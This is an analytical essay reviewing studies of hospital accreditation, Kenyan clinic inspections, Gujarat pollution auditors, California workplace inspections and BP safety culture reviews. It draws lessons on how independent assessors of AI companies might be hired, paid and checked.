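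Hospital staff can behave differently when they know an inspector is watching, but not for a visitor they take for an ordinary patient. In *Effect of a multifaceted intervention to improve clinical quality of care*, King, Powell-Jackson and colleagues (2021) used visitors posing as patients to test SafeCare, a programme that the non-profit PharmAccess runs in several African countries. PharmAccess had designed the standards with COHSASA and the Joint Commission's international arm, adapting the programmes already described for clinics with little money.

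The trial included 237 private facilities in Tanzania, about half of them church-affiliated. SafeCare's assessors scored each one on 170 standards, from management to surgery. A randomly chosen half then received an improvement plan, mentoring visits and training, and could apply for a loan. The other half received only a simple report of their score. Because SafeCare assessed both groups, the trial can show the effect of the extra support but not the effect of the assessment.

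About two years later, PharmAccess staff scored the facilities again. The researchers also sent fieldworkers who did not know which facilities had received support. Some watched staff treat patients and noted whether the staff followed infection-control rules, such as using a new needle to draw blood. Others were healthy people who pretended to have asthma, tuberculosis, a non-malarial fever or an upper respiratory infection, and recorded the care they got. Managers had agreed to undercover visits within a three-month period but did not know the dates. Based on a later telephone survey, the researchers classed only 48 of the 909 visits as detected.

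Supported facilities finished with an average SafeCare score of 55.2%, against 50.8% for the others. Their staff followed infection-control rules in 56.9% of the situations that called for them, against 54.7% at the others. The undercover patients received correct care on 27.0% of visits to supported facilities and 29.2% of visits to the others.

Infection control may have improved slightly. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 4.7 percentage points, and a gain of 2.3 points became statistically significant after adjusting for patients' age and sex and the type of situation. For the undercover patients, the interval runs from −8.6 to 3.1 points, so an improvement of more than about three points is unlikely. Staff in both groups cleaned their hands in less than 9% of the cases where they should have, but they almost always handled needles safely.

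Limited support could explain the poor result without counting against the idea, but the trial was probably still a fair test of the programme as it normally runs. Facilities received an average of three mentoring visits instead of the planned five, and less than a third of the planned training. Only two obtained loans. King and colleagues add that this amount of support is not unusual for SafeCare elsewhere in Africa.

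The trial also provides rare direct evidence on the detection question, because it measured both the assessor's opinion of a facility and the care that patients received there. Facilities with a higher SafeCare level treated the undercover patients correctly somewhat more often. The rank correlation was weak, at 0.225, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. SafeCare level had no significant association with infection control.

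In Zambia, the Quality Assurance Project evaluated a national accreditation programme that offered hospitals consultation and education instead of punitive inspections. King and colleagues reported that accreditation scores rose there too, while other measures of quality hardly changed.

### Kenyan inspectors who could recommend closure

A low SafeCare score carried no penalty. Kenya adopted a harsher system in 2016, and Bedoya, Das and Dolinger tested it in a much larger trial (*Randomized Regulation*, 2022). Kenya had been inspecting about 4% of its health facilities each year, usually after a complaint or a serious accident. Even that was more than many neighbouring countries did. Dolinger, of the World Bank, told Exemplars in Global Health that only one in five African countries regularly inspects health facilities in practice (*Kenya shows how clear regulations and regular inspections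 improve quality*).

Under the new rules, government inspectors scored facilities on a checklist of up to 471 items, and the score determined what happened next.

| Score | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 10% or less, or no valid licence | Recommendation to close immediately |
| 11–40% | Three months to improve before the next inspection |
| 41–60% | Six months to improve before the next inspection |
| 61–75% | Next inspection after a year |
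| Above 75% | Next inspection after two years |

A facility in either of the two warning bands was supposed to close if it had not moved up a band by its third inspection. This rule threatened many facilities, because 97% had scored 60% or less in a survey before the reform.

The trial covered all 1,348 health facilities in three counties. Bedoya and colleagues sorted them into 273 local markets and assigned whole markets at random, so they could also see whether patients moved between clinics. In 90 markets, inspectors visited and applied the rules. In another 96, they also posted a grade from A to D in each facility, and the inspectors' colleagues handed out 65,000 leaflets explaining the results. The remaining 87 markets stayed under the old system.

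Three to eight months after the inspections ended, the researchers scored every facility they could on the same checklist. Facilities in inspected markets scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the rest, an improvement of 15%. Private facilities gained 6.3 points and public ones 2.8, although the government gave neither any extra money. The largest improvements were in buildings, equipment and supplies, which cost far more than posting written procedures. The gains were still present months after the inspections, so the facilities had clearly done more than prepare for a visit.

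Comparing Kenya with Tanzania does not show that Kenya succeeded because it could shut clinics down. Bedoya and colleagues put the gain for similar private facilities in Kenya at 23%, against 8.5% for Tanzania's SafeCare, which cost 26 to 28 times as much per facility. SafeCare cost just over $8,000 per facility, so the Kenyan inspections cost about $300. But the two trials used different checklists, and the Tanzanian comparison group was also under pressure. During that trial, Tanzania's government was rating nearly all of the facilities, and staff feared that a poor rating could close them. The SafeCare scores of the comparison facilities, which received no support, rose by 8.7 points, perhaps partly for this reason, so the trial may understate SafeCare's effect.

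Enforcement in Kenya was also weak. Closing a facility took an average of 70 days after the inspector's report, although the rules allowed only one day. Only 6% of facilities went through all three inspections before the trial ended. Most closures were for missing licences, and many closed clinics reopened, often still without a licence, or new ones took their place. If sanctions drove the improvement, they did so mainly because managers believed they would be enforced.

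The best facilities improved too, although they had the least to fear from inspection. Bedoya and colleagues suspect that competition was the reason. When a poor clinic is forced to improve, a better clinic nearby may spend money to stay ahead of it. They say they did not design the trial to test this.

Facilities that had to display a public grade did not improve measurably more than facilities that were only inspected. Patients may already have known roughly which clinics were good, since private clinics with higher scores charged more even before the reform, and patients can easily see some problems, such as a missing sink. Publishing an assessor's findings could matter more where outsiders cannot judge safety for themselves.

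The Kenyan result has two limits. First, the checklist mainly covers whether a clinic has what it needs for safe care, and staff may not use what it has. Before the inspections, staff followed hand-hygiene rules in only 2% of the observed situations that called for them, and a higher checklist score does not prove that they followed the rules more often afterward. Second, Bedoya and colleagues had no data on deaths or infections because Kenya's records are too incomplete. They assume that better-equipped clinics harm fewer patients.

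The inspectors were also unusually good. The government trained a group of candidates for the trial and picked the best 12, and facilities reported very little corruption. A country that expanded inspection quickly might not find hundreds more inspectors as good.

### Death rates and accreditation

The African trials could not count deaths reliably. Other studies did count them, but without assigning hospitals at random. Two of these, from South Korea, point in accreditation's favour. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* (Chun, Lee and Lee, 2020) compared deaths within 30 days of admission in the three years before and after 183 hospitals gained accreditation in 2014. The death rate fell from 7.34% to 6.15% for heart attacks, from 4.64% to 3.80% for strokes caused by a blocked artery, and from 18.52% to 15.81% for strokes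 caused by bleeding.

The yearly figures make the result for bleeding strokes much less convincing. The death rate had already fallen from 20.5% three years before accreditation to 17.4% in the last year before it, and it was 17.3% in the first year afterwards. The death rate from heart attacks fell more sharply after accreditation, from 7.3% to 6.5% in a year. But the study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of accreditation from that of, say, a better drug that every Korean hospital started using at the time.

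The same three researchers then added a comparison group in *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* (Lee, Chun and Lee, 2021). They found that 1.51% of heart attack patients died within 30 days in accredited hospitals, compared with 3.29% in others. The odds of death were 55% lower in accredited hospitals before adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals, but only about 15% lower after it. Accredited hospitals had twice as many doctors per bed, among other advantages, and differences that the researchers could not measure might explain the remaining gap. Patients of accredited hospitals were no less likely to be readmitted, and after adjustment they stayed longer.

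The two papers give oddly different death rates for heart attacks in accredited hospitals, 6.15% and 1.51%. The later paper includes only deaths after a patient's first diagnosis since 2010, which may explain part of the gap. Chun works for the body that accredits Korean hospitals.

In Denmark, hospitals that do well in an accreditation survey have fewer deaths than hospitals that do badly, according to Lee and colleagues' summary of the evidence. In a comparison covering 80 diseases, 4.14% of patients died within 30 days at fully accredited hospitals and 4.28% at partially accredited ones. After adjustment, the odds of death were 17% lower at the fully accredited hospitals (confidence interval 4% to 28% lower). Readmissions did not differ.

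The lower death rate at the better performers suggests that the surveyors could to some extent tell better hospitals from worse ones, but it cannot show that surveys save lives, because every hospital in the comparison had been surveyed. This is still better evidence of surveyors' ability to judge hospitals than the American re-inspections gave for the Joint Commission. Denmark has nevertheless abolished accreditation for its public hospitals.

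Indonesian law has required hospital accreditation since 2009. *Hospitals accreditation status in Indonesia* (Wardhani, van Dijk and Utarini, 2019) found no significant difference in mortality between accredited and unaccredited hospitals in East Java, but the evidence is weak. Fewer than half of the province's 346 hospitals had submitted performance figures, and one of the two mortality measures was missing for 77% of them. The study also did not adjust mortality for how ill the patients were, although accredited hospitals were larger and probably received more difficult cases.

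### Seventy-six studies and the claim about safety culture

*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues, 2021) reviews 76 studies from 22 countries, published between 2000 and early 2020. Only the KwaZulu-Natal trial assigned hospitals at random. Many of the others compared hospitals at a single point in time or compared the same hospitals before and after accreditation. Of the 76 studies, 21 covered just one hospital.

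The review concludes that accreditation consistently improves the process of care, efficiency and safety culture, and shortens patients' stays. The studies conflict on mortality and hospital infections. Patient satisfaction and readmissions seem unrelated to accreditation. Four studies found that accreditation made staff more stressed.

Hussein and colleagues reached these conclusions largely by counting studies. After setting aside the weakest, they classed 18 of 26 studies of clinical performance as positive and eight as neutral. A study counted as positive if all or most of its results were significantly favourable. This method has the same weakness as Pellegrini's tally of American articles. The reviewers also said the South African trial was not good enough to generalise from, though its design protects it from biases that affect nearly all the other studies. Hussein worked in the hospital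 accreditation department of Saudi Arabia's national accreditor.

Bedoya and colleagues cite two earlier, stricter systematic reviews that between them accepted only two studies of inspection in health care, the South African trial and a study that followed all of England's acute hospital trusts over time. The reviewers remained uncertain whether inspection had any effect.

The review's most relevant finding on whether outsiders can change a safety culture is also one of its least supported. It rests on five studies of culture and management, four of which surveyed staff. In Hungarian hospitals that piloted an accreditation programme, staff reported a better patient safety culture. In South Korea, accreditation was associated with a better safety climate for reporting medication errors. A third survey, repeated over time, found that a hospital's culture became less hierarchical. The fourth,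 of nurses at a Korean general hospital, found no change in how they saw safety management. The fifth study examined clinical care and personnel management in 311 Australian hospitals.

Three of the four surveys found that staff gave better answers. That is evidence about safety climate, but climate scores can miss serious weaknesses, as they did in the helicopter squadron that scored well shortly before its accident. The timing of a survey may also matter. One study in the review found that nurses were more anxious and depressed while preparing for accreditation, and slept better and liked their jobs more once it was over. Staff surveyed a few weeks after passing may therefore give more positive answers because they are relieved.

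A less hierarchical culture would be a valuable result if it is real. At the Ontario hospital with the pre-ticked surgical checklists, the surgeons' authority was one reason nurses recorded steps that had not happened. But in the South African trial, the higher a hospital's final accreditation score, the less its nurses felt they took part in decisions. Salmon and colleagues suggest that hospitals may do better in accreditation when doctors and managers take charge of the preparations. If so, a hospital could raise its score by giving orders and also make its nurses less likely to speak up about a danger.

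### Checking care or checking the arrangements for it

Much of the disagreement between these studies may come from differences in what the inspectors examined. The Korean accreditation programme allows a rough test of this, because it scores hospitals separately on patient care and administration. Chun and colleagues found that hospitals meeting the patient care standard had far lower odds of death from heart attacks (odds ratio 0.16, confidence interval 0.04 to 0.76). Meeting the administration standard had no significant association with deaths from any of the three conditions. The odds ratio for patient care is suspiciously low, and its confidence interval is so wide that the true association could be modest. Still, we would expect this contrast if only some of an accreditor's criteria were closely related to patient survival.

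Norway's health regulator has taken this idea much further by inspecting how hospitals handle a single condition, sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors need to recognise and treat it quickly. In 2015 the regulator began a four-year project to find out whether its inspections lead emergency departments to do so. It uses a stepped-wedge design, inspecting hospitals at different times and comparing them with those still waiting. This avoids the main weakness of Chun and colleagues' before-and-after study, because a new drug would help both the inspected and the waiting hospitals.

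The project's first study, *Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments, time to treatment*, used electronic patient records from 24 hospitals to measure how well they followed sepsis guidelines. It also examined whether delays in diagnosis were associated with later treatment, and later treatment with more deaths. Unlike COHSASA, the regulator therefore has a measure of what happened to individual patients and a way to check that the measure matters for survival, though these baseline figures cannot show whether inspection works.

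Records can be wrong, as the video study of surgical checklists in Copenhagen showed. But a false treatment time is probably harder to sustain than a false tick on a checklist, because the time has to fit with the patient's other notes and test results.

Poor performers also have the most room to improve. Hussein and colleagues describe another stepped-wedge study in which accreditation significantly improved aspects of care that had missed their targets in the six months before the survey. An inspector with 6,000 criteria to check will spend much of the visit confirming that the hospital already meets them. If the records show beforehand that a hospital treats sepsis late, the inspector can spend the visit finding out why.

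A narrow inspection can miss harm outside its scope. If a hospital treated sepsis faster by moving nurses away from stroke patients, its sepsis records would show only the improvement.

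## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and workplace inspectors in California

The hospital studies are limited because good care is hard to measure. Factory pollution and workplace injuries are easier to measure without relying on the assessor. A second person can put a probe into the same chimney, and insurers count injury claims whether or not an inspector has visited. Economists have used such measurements to test private auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat and government safety inspectors in California.

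### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year, because the state's own inspections seemed to be failing. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

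The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify the team every two years. An audit firm could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

These safeguards did not work, as the low prices of audits strongly suggested. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and both auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless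 for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry then sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them, and lost.

### What the experiment changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to study all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly assigned about half to be audited under new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the rest stayed under the old system.

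At plants under the reformed audit system, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and the plants had to accept them. The researchers paid each auditor from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same places and with the same methods, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew how likely a check was but not where the next one would be.

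In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

(auditor's reading − college's reading) / standard deviation of the colleges' readings

and averaged the results into a single score, giving water and air equal weight. Zero meant that the auditor and the college agreed. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

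Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at some plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants had no warning that anyone might check their work, and the results affected neither their pay nor the regulator's decisions. This let the researchers compare what ordinary auditors reported with the pollution measured at the chimney.

### Reported and actual pollution

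Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in boiler smoke. The colleges found 59% of plants above the limit. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
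| Reformed plants | 39% | 14% |

The cluster of audit readings below the limit is better explained by auditors skipping the measurement and writing down a plausible number than by factories cutting their emissions. If factories had cleaned up just enough to comply, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too. It is harder to rule out that factories ran their filters only for the auditors, whose visits they knew about in advance, and some probably did. But if that explained the cluster, the audits would have contained more very low readings than the surprise checks, and they contained fewer.

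Across all the pollutants, ordinary audits showed about 84% of readings within the limits, and the colleges' checks showed 56%. Duflo and colleagues treat the gap of 29 percentage points as the rate of false compliance. The reform cut that rate by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained, as the cluster in the table shows. In a typical year, roughly three in ten plants in each group filed no audit.

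The reform caused reported pollution to rise while actual pollution fell, so anyone who saw only the official audit reports would have concluded that it made pollution worse. Auditors at reformed plants reported levels 0.10 standard deviations higher than auditors elsewhere. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey of emissions found that the reformed plants were polluting 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the fall at 28%.

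Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest fifth or so of plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance, and air pollution did not fall measurably. The dirtiest plants probably responded most because they faced the harshest penalties, while a plant slightly over the limit risked little if an auditor reported it honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half.

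The average also depends on a few very high readings at plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimated fall from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers believe the extreme readings were real, because those plants had records of breaking the rules and their other samples also showed high pollution. That is a good reason to keep the readings, but the experiment is still better evidence about auditors' honesty than about how much pollution fell.

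### Which part of the reform mattered

The experiment cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or re-measurement had the largest effect, because every reformed plant got all of them. The researchers had 473 plants, too few to test each part separately. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor whom nobody checks can accept a higher fee and still invent the readings. An auditor chosen by the factory may still want a reputation for leniency, even with occasional checks, because it brings in business.

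The effect of the accuracy bonus can be partly separated from that of the other reforms because the bonus started a year later. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been drifting down, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, although something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests that the checks also improved accuracy on their own. Near the end of the experiment, auditors who had recently had a reading checked reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too.

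The experiment does rule out the possibility that the reform only attracted more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Comparing each firm with itself over the two years, the researchers found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a reformed plant than at one under the old system. A firm's honesty therefore depended on who had hired it and whether anyone would check its work.

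More frequent inspection achieved much less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a companion experiment that doubled how often the regulator's own staff inspected randomly chosen plants. Those plants were more than twice as likely to be cited for violations, but their compliance rose only slightly. According to an earlier version of the paper, the extra visits did not make the regulator more likely to find extreme polluters.

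One reason is that the regulator was already concentrating on the plants it thought were worst. Some could expect ten visits a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspecting a plant the regulator had chosen reduced pollution three times as much as inspecting one at random. They nevertheless judged the regulator's information on pollution to be poor, which was the problem the audit reform addressed.

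### From an experiment to a state programme

A regulator may find it hard to run such a system without a team of economists. *The plumbing of third party audits* (2017), a blog post written from the viewpoint of Indian officials, objected that motivated research staff had supervised the checks and that weak public agencies could not sustain two layers of auditing. The post favored testing a simpler system with one layer instead.

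Gujarat adopted much of the design anyway in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random and factories pay a fixed fee. 3ie, a non-profit that supported the experiment, adds that academic auditors recheck the work. Neither account mentions a bonus for accuracy.

Some evidence supports the critic. India's national audit office, the CAG, reported in *Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat* (2022) that the public had no access to the environmental information in the audits. It also checked the audit reports of 26 plants for 2017 to 2019, and only six assessed how much air pollution the plant emitted in total. The office was checking what the reports covered, so this does not mean that auditors had gone back to inventing readings. But randomly assigning auditors cannot make a report useful if it leaves out total emissions, the most important number.

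In August 2025 India's government issued national rules that also assign environmental auditors at random. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary, points out that the rules do not require anyone to publish the audit reports. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails, but only with written reasons and a senior official's approval. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs pooled fees, auditor rotation and repeat audits of the riskiest sites.

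The question of who should hire the assessor also arises for AI. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours having a regulator pick the auditor or a central fund pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues would accept the company paying if the fee did not depend on the result.

### Random inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, inspected randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 inspected firms with 409 that had not been inspected. They matched each inspected firm with one of similar size in the same industry and region. All the firms had a single site and at least ten employees.

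Random selection matters here because regulators often inspect a workplace after a serious accident. Injury rates tend to fall after a bad year anyway, so these inspections would seem to help even if they did nothing.

The researchers also had to avoid companies' own injury logs. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order companies to improve them, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if no more people get hurt. Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s after the federal regulator fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. His team used workers' compensation claims instead, because an inspection does not change the incentives to file them.

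Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than the comparison firms. Costs may have fallen further than injuries because inspections prevented more of the serious ones, but a few very expensive claims can also shift the total.

The inspections did not seem to harm the firms. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effects on growth were also too small to distinguish from zero.

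| Outcome | Estimated effect of inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to 5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to 3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to 8.8% |

These intervals make it unlikely that inspections eliminate more than a very small share of jobs. The effect on sales is much less certain, and a loss of several per cent remains possible.

Levine described the design to Congress as the "gold standard", but the US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence only as moderate. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn the inspected firms, so they had to build a comparison group themselves instead of using the listed firms that were not picked. Inspectors could also skip some of the selected firms, and a few of these may have ended up in the comparison group. Injuries had followed similar trends in both groups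 before the inspections, so the fall in injuries was probably real, but the 9.4% figure is less certain than one from a true randomised trial would be.

The benefit seemed to last at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined, whereas the fall in deaths during American hospital surveys disappeared within weeks. A likely reason is that a guard bolted onto a machine stays there after the inspector leaves, while hospital staff become less attentive once a survey ends. This can't be confirmed from the study because the researchers did not record what each firm changed. Levine suggests that firms may have corrected violations, learned something from the inspector or paid more attention to safety.

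The study does not measure deterrence either. If the uninspected firms also took more care because an inspector might come, the programme did more good than the comparison shows.

### Safer firms and safer certificates

Cal/OSHA chose which firms to visit, but companies can also volunteer for assessment. OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, and the very widely used ISO 45001 is based on it. OHSAS 18001 required a company to adopt certain processes and procedures, but not to have a low injury rate. If sceptics are right that assessment only produces paperwork, a standard like this should do little for safety.

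Safe companies may be the ones that apply for certification, so a low injury rate among certified companies would not prove the sceptics wrong. Levine gave Congress an example involving a US government scheme that admits only workplaces with below-average injury rates. Suppose 100 average firms adopt a safety method that does nothing. Two years later, some will have had fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. The members will then look safer than average and seem to have improved since adopting the method.

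*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) tried to separate the effect of certification from the tendency of safer workplaces to seek it. The study combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with government data on injuries at individual American workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. The study then matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how their records changed over time. It estimated that certification itself reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and by 24% for cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties.

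A company that wants a safe supplier can benefit from both effects, since it only needs to know that certified suppliers are safer on average. A government deciding whether to make certification compulsory should care only about the 20%, because reluctant firms would have to get certified too.

That 20% figure is less certain than the California result. Suppose a company hires a safety manager who fixes hazards and also applies for the certificate. Injuries would fall after certification even if the certificate contributed nothing, and matching companies on their past records would not account for this. A study of roughly 300 certified workplaces that chose to apply is therefore not conclusive proof, although BSI, which sells certification, described it that way. Research from other countries is also less favourable.

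The injury data are weaker too. They come from a government survey that relies on employers' logs. Michaels, a former head of the federal workplace safety regulator, told Congress that the survey picks up only 40% to 70% of cases. The true reduction could be larger than 20% if certification made companies keep better logs, or smaller if it made managers more eager to report few injuries.

Still, the study is evidence that a standard made up of procedures can affect what happens on the shop floor. In KwaZulu-Natal, new infection-control procedures did not bring soap to most hospital wards, but the American companies could probably better afford to do what their standard required.

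### What a second measurement makes possible

Assessment worked best where the assessor did not depend on the organisation under review and where a bad finding had consequences. Gujarat's auditors reported more honestly when factories could no longer choose them and someone checked their readings. Factories cut their pollution when they had reason to fear the regulator. California's inspectors worked for the state, whereas American hospitals hire their own accreditors, the largest of which missed most serious deficiencies. Nobody has shown that being hired by the hospitals caused those misses, and companies generally hire their own safety certifiers too, so this arrangement may not always make assessments unreliable.

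Gujarat's experience is also evidence against CMS's decision to replace its re-surveys with observers. An observer could have watched an auditor sample a chimney correctly without ever learning what number the auditor reported.

Safety culture is harder to verify because no instrument can measure it. When an auditor and a college disagreed about a chimney's emissions, the researchers could treat the college's reading as close to the truth. If two assessors interview the same staff about whether managers listen to safety concerns, they may disagree because people spoke more freely to one of them, or agree because the managers misled both.

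Paying AI assessors for accuracy could even backfire. An assessor who earns more for matching a second assessor has a reason to report whatever the second is likely to conclude, which will often be the conventional view of the company. In Gujarat, by contrast, the easiest way to match the college's reading was to measure the pollution.

Outcomes are also a poorer guide to safety when failures are rare. Injuries in dangerous industries are common enough to detect a 9% difference among about 800 small firms. An AI developer might take serious risks for years without an accident, and there are only a few leading developers to compare.

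Some safety practices inside an AI company can be measured a second time, as Gujarat's smoke was. A second team could recount how many reported problems the company's staff fixed before releasing a model, and a central fund could pay the first assessor less if their count was wrong. A recount would not show whether an engineer who asks for a delay gets a fair hearing. But Cal/OSHA's inspections reduced injuries without anyone measuring what managers valued, so an assessor may be able to make a company safer without first assessing its culture.

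## Safety culture assessments at BP, Transocean and Boeing

Assessors have to infer safety culture from what people say, do and write down. Outsiders have assessed it this way at the oil company BP, the drilling contractor Transocean and the aircraft maker Boeing, in two cases only weeks before a disaster. The strong form of the sceptics' claim is that no outsider can know an organisation's safety culture. If that is right, the assessors' findings should bear little relation to what investigators later discovered.

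### Texas City before the explosion

In late 2004 the manager of BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, hired a consultancy, the Telos Group, to find the "brutal facts" about safety there. The consultants surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112 and reported in January 2005. On 23 March an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, describes what Telos had found and how BP responded.

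Telos reported that managers rewarded production and staying within budget above all else, and that equipment was in poor condition. It found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and its consultants had never seen such intense worry among the people who worked closest to the equipment. Senior contractors also pointed out hazards that they said other plants in the area did not have.

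Workers thought managers cared too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. Telos's explanation was that an injury counted against a manager immediately, while the consequences of saving money on maintenance might not appear until years later, when someone else had the job.

Telos identified the problem very clearly before the explosion. The faults its report named, including neglected equipment, thin staffing and poor training, were among those that investigators later found had contributed to the accident. The Chemical Safety Board chose which findings to quote after the explosion, however, so its summary may make the consultants look more far-sighted than their full report would.

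The refinery's leaders accepted the findings. BP's refining leadership had ordered the refinery to cut its 2005 budget by 25%, and the refinery manager, who argued that this was too deep, had won back less than half of the cut. In February the refinery's leaders presented the findings to two of BP's senior refining executives and asked for $41 million of the cuts to be restored in 2006. The executives considered stepping in further but decided against it because the refinery's personal injury rate had improved. On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the manager summarised the Telos results for his supervisors and added that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

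He could say this because BP mostly measured what engineers call personal safety, which covers falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, rather than process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. The refinery reported its best ever injury rate in 2004, but its accidental releases of oil, gas and other materials had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

Two months was too short to repair years of neglect across the refinery, but it was probably long enough to fix particular dangers. Managers knew before the fatal start-up that three pieces of equipment on the unit were faulty, including an instrument that measured the liquid level in a tower, and they went ahead without repairing them. The operators then overfilled the tower. The Texas City accident was mainly a failure to act on a warning, and the executives who controlled the budget had the most power to act.

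The refinery also had evidence about safety practice that did not depend on anyone's opinion. Its computers recorded the liquid level each time operators started up the tower. In more than three-quarters of start-ups over the previous five years, the level had gone above the range the instrument could measure. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look at the records. An assessor with access to the records could have discovered the repeated overfilling without interviewing anyone.

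### How the Baker panel studied BP

After the explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent review of its safety culture and give the reviewers full access to company records and staff. BP formed and paid for an 11-member panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel's report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) covers all five of BP's American refineries and explains its methods in unusual detail.

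One method was an anonymous survey in which staff and contractors responded to 65 statements, including that workers don't bother to report minor incidents and near misses. To protect anonymity, the panel promised not to publish results for any group of fewer than 15 people. Of 10,298 people, 7,451 (72%) took part. The panel received 3,467 responses at Texas City, about three times as many as Telos had collected.

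A survey like this can reach almost everyone, but it measures only safety climate, and some respondents may know little about the matter. Researchers who study hospital accreditation also rely on staff surveys and face the same limitation. Because the panel had written its own questions, it could compare BP's refineries and types of job with one another, but it had no results from other companies or earlier years to compare with BP's.

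The panel set a sensibly strict standard for a good result. It thought managers should look into any statement that drew more than 20% negative answers, and considered this especially important above 25%. Such a rule would have drawn attention to the minority whose warning had little influence in the Dutch helicopter squadron's survey.

The panel and its staff also interviewed more than 700 people. Hourly workers spoke without a company lawyer or union official present. The interviewers made no transcript, offered anonymity and promised not to tell BP what anyone said. Senior managers had less privacy, because a BP lawyer attended their interviews. The panel believed the managers were candid, but a manager who thought head office had cut the safety budget too far would have had to say so in front of BP's lawyer.

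Technical consultants compared BP's safety procedures with actual practice to find out whether the procedures were only "paper systems". Teams of five or six spent two weeks at each of four refineries, and another firm's audit covered Texas City. At the refinery in Whiting, Indiana, the consultants found a fault in devices that protect a tower from excess pressure and judged it an imminent hazard. Operators had recorded abnormal readings for seven of the eight devices every quarter for two years. The records were accurate, but nobody had acted on them. BP fixed the fault quickly once the consultants pointed it out.

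The panel's conclusions were close to those of Telos. BP had treated falling injury rates as proof of good process safety, and staff at Texas City, Toledo and Whiting lacked a trusting and open relationship with management. The panel judged the Cherry Point refinery to be very open and trusting, but found that staff at all five refineries tolerated serious departures from safe practice.

The panel was more cautious about money than Telos had been. It said it lacked the information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety. BP had given the panel a great deal of material, which together with documents from other sources came to over 340,000 pages, but it had kept back legally privileged documents and some emails. Nobody carried out a forensic search of the company's email, one of the likeliest places to find any discussion among executives of trading safety for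 savings.

Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, judged the panel's work independent and credible even though BP funded it. The Independent reported that BP had agreed to adopt all of the panel's recommendations, including five years of checks by an independent monitor.

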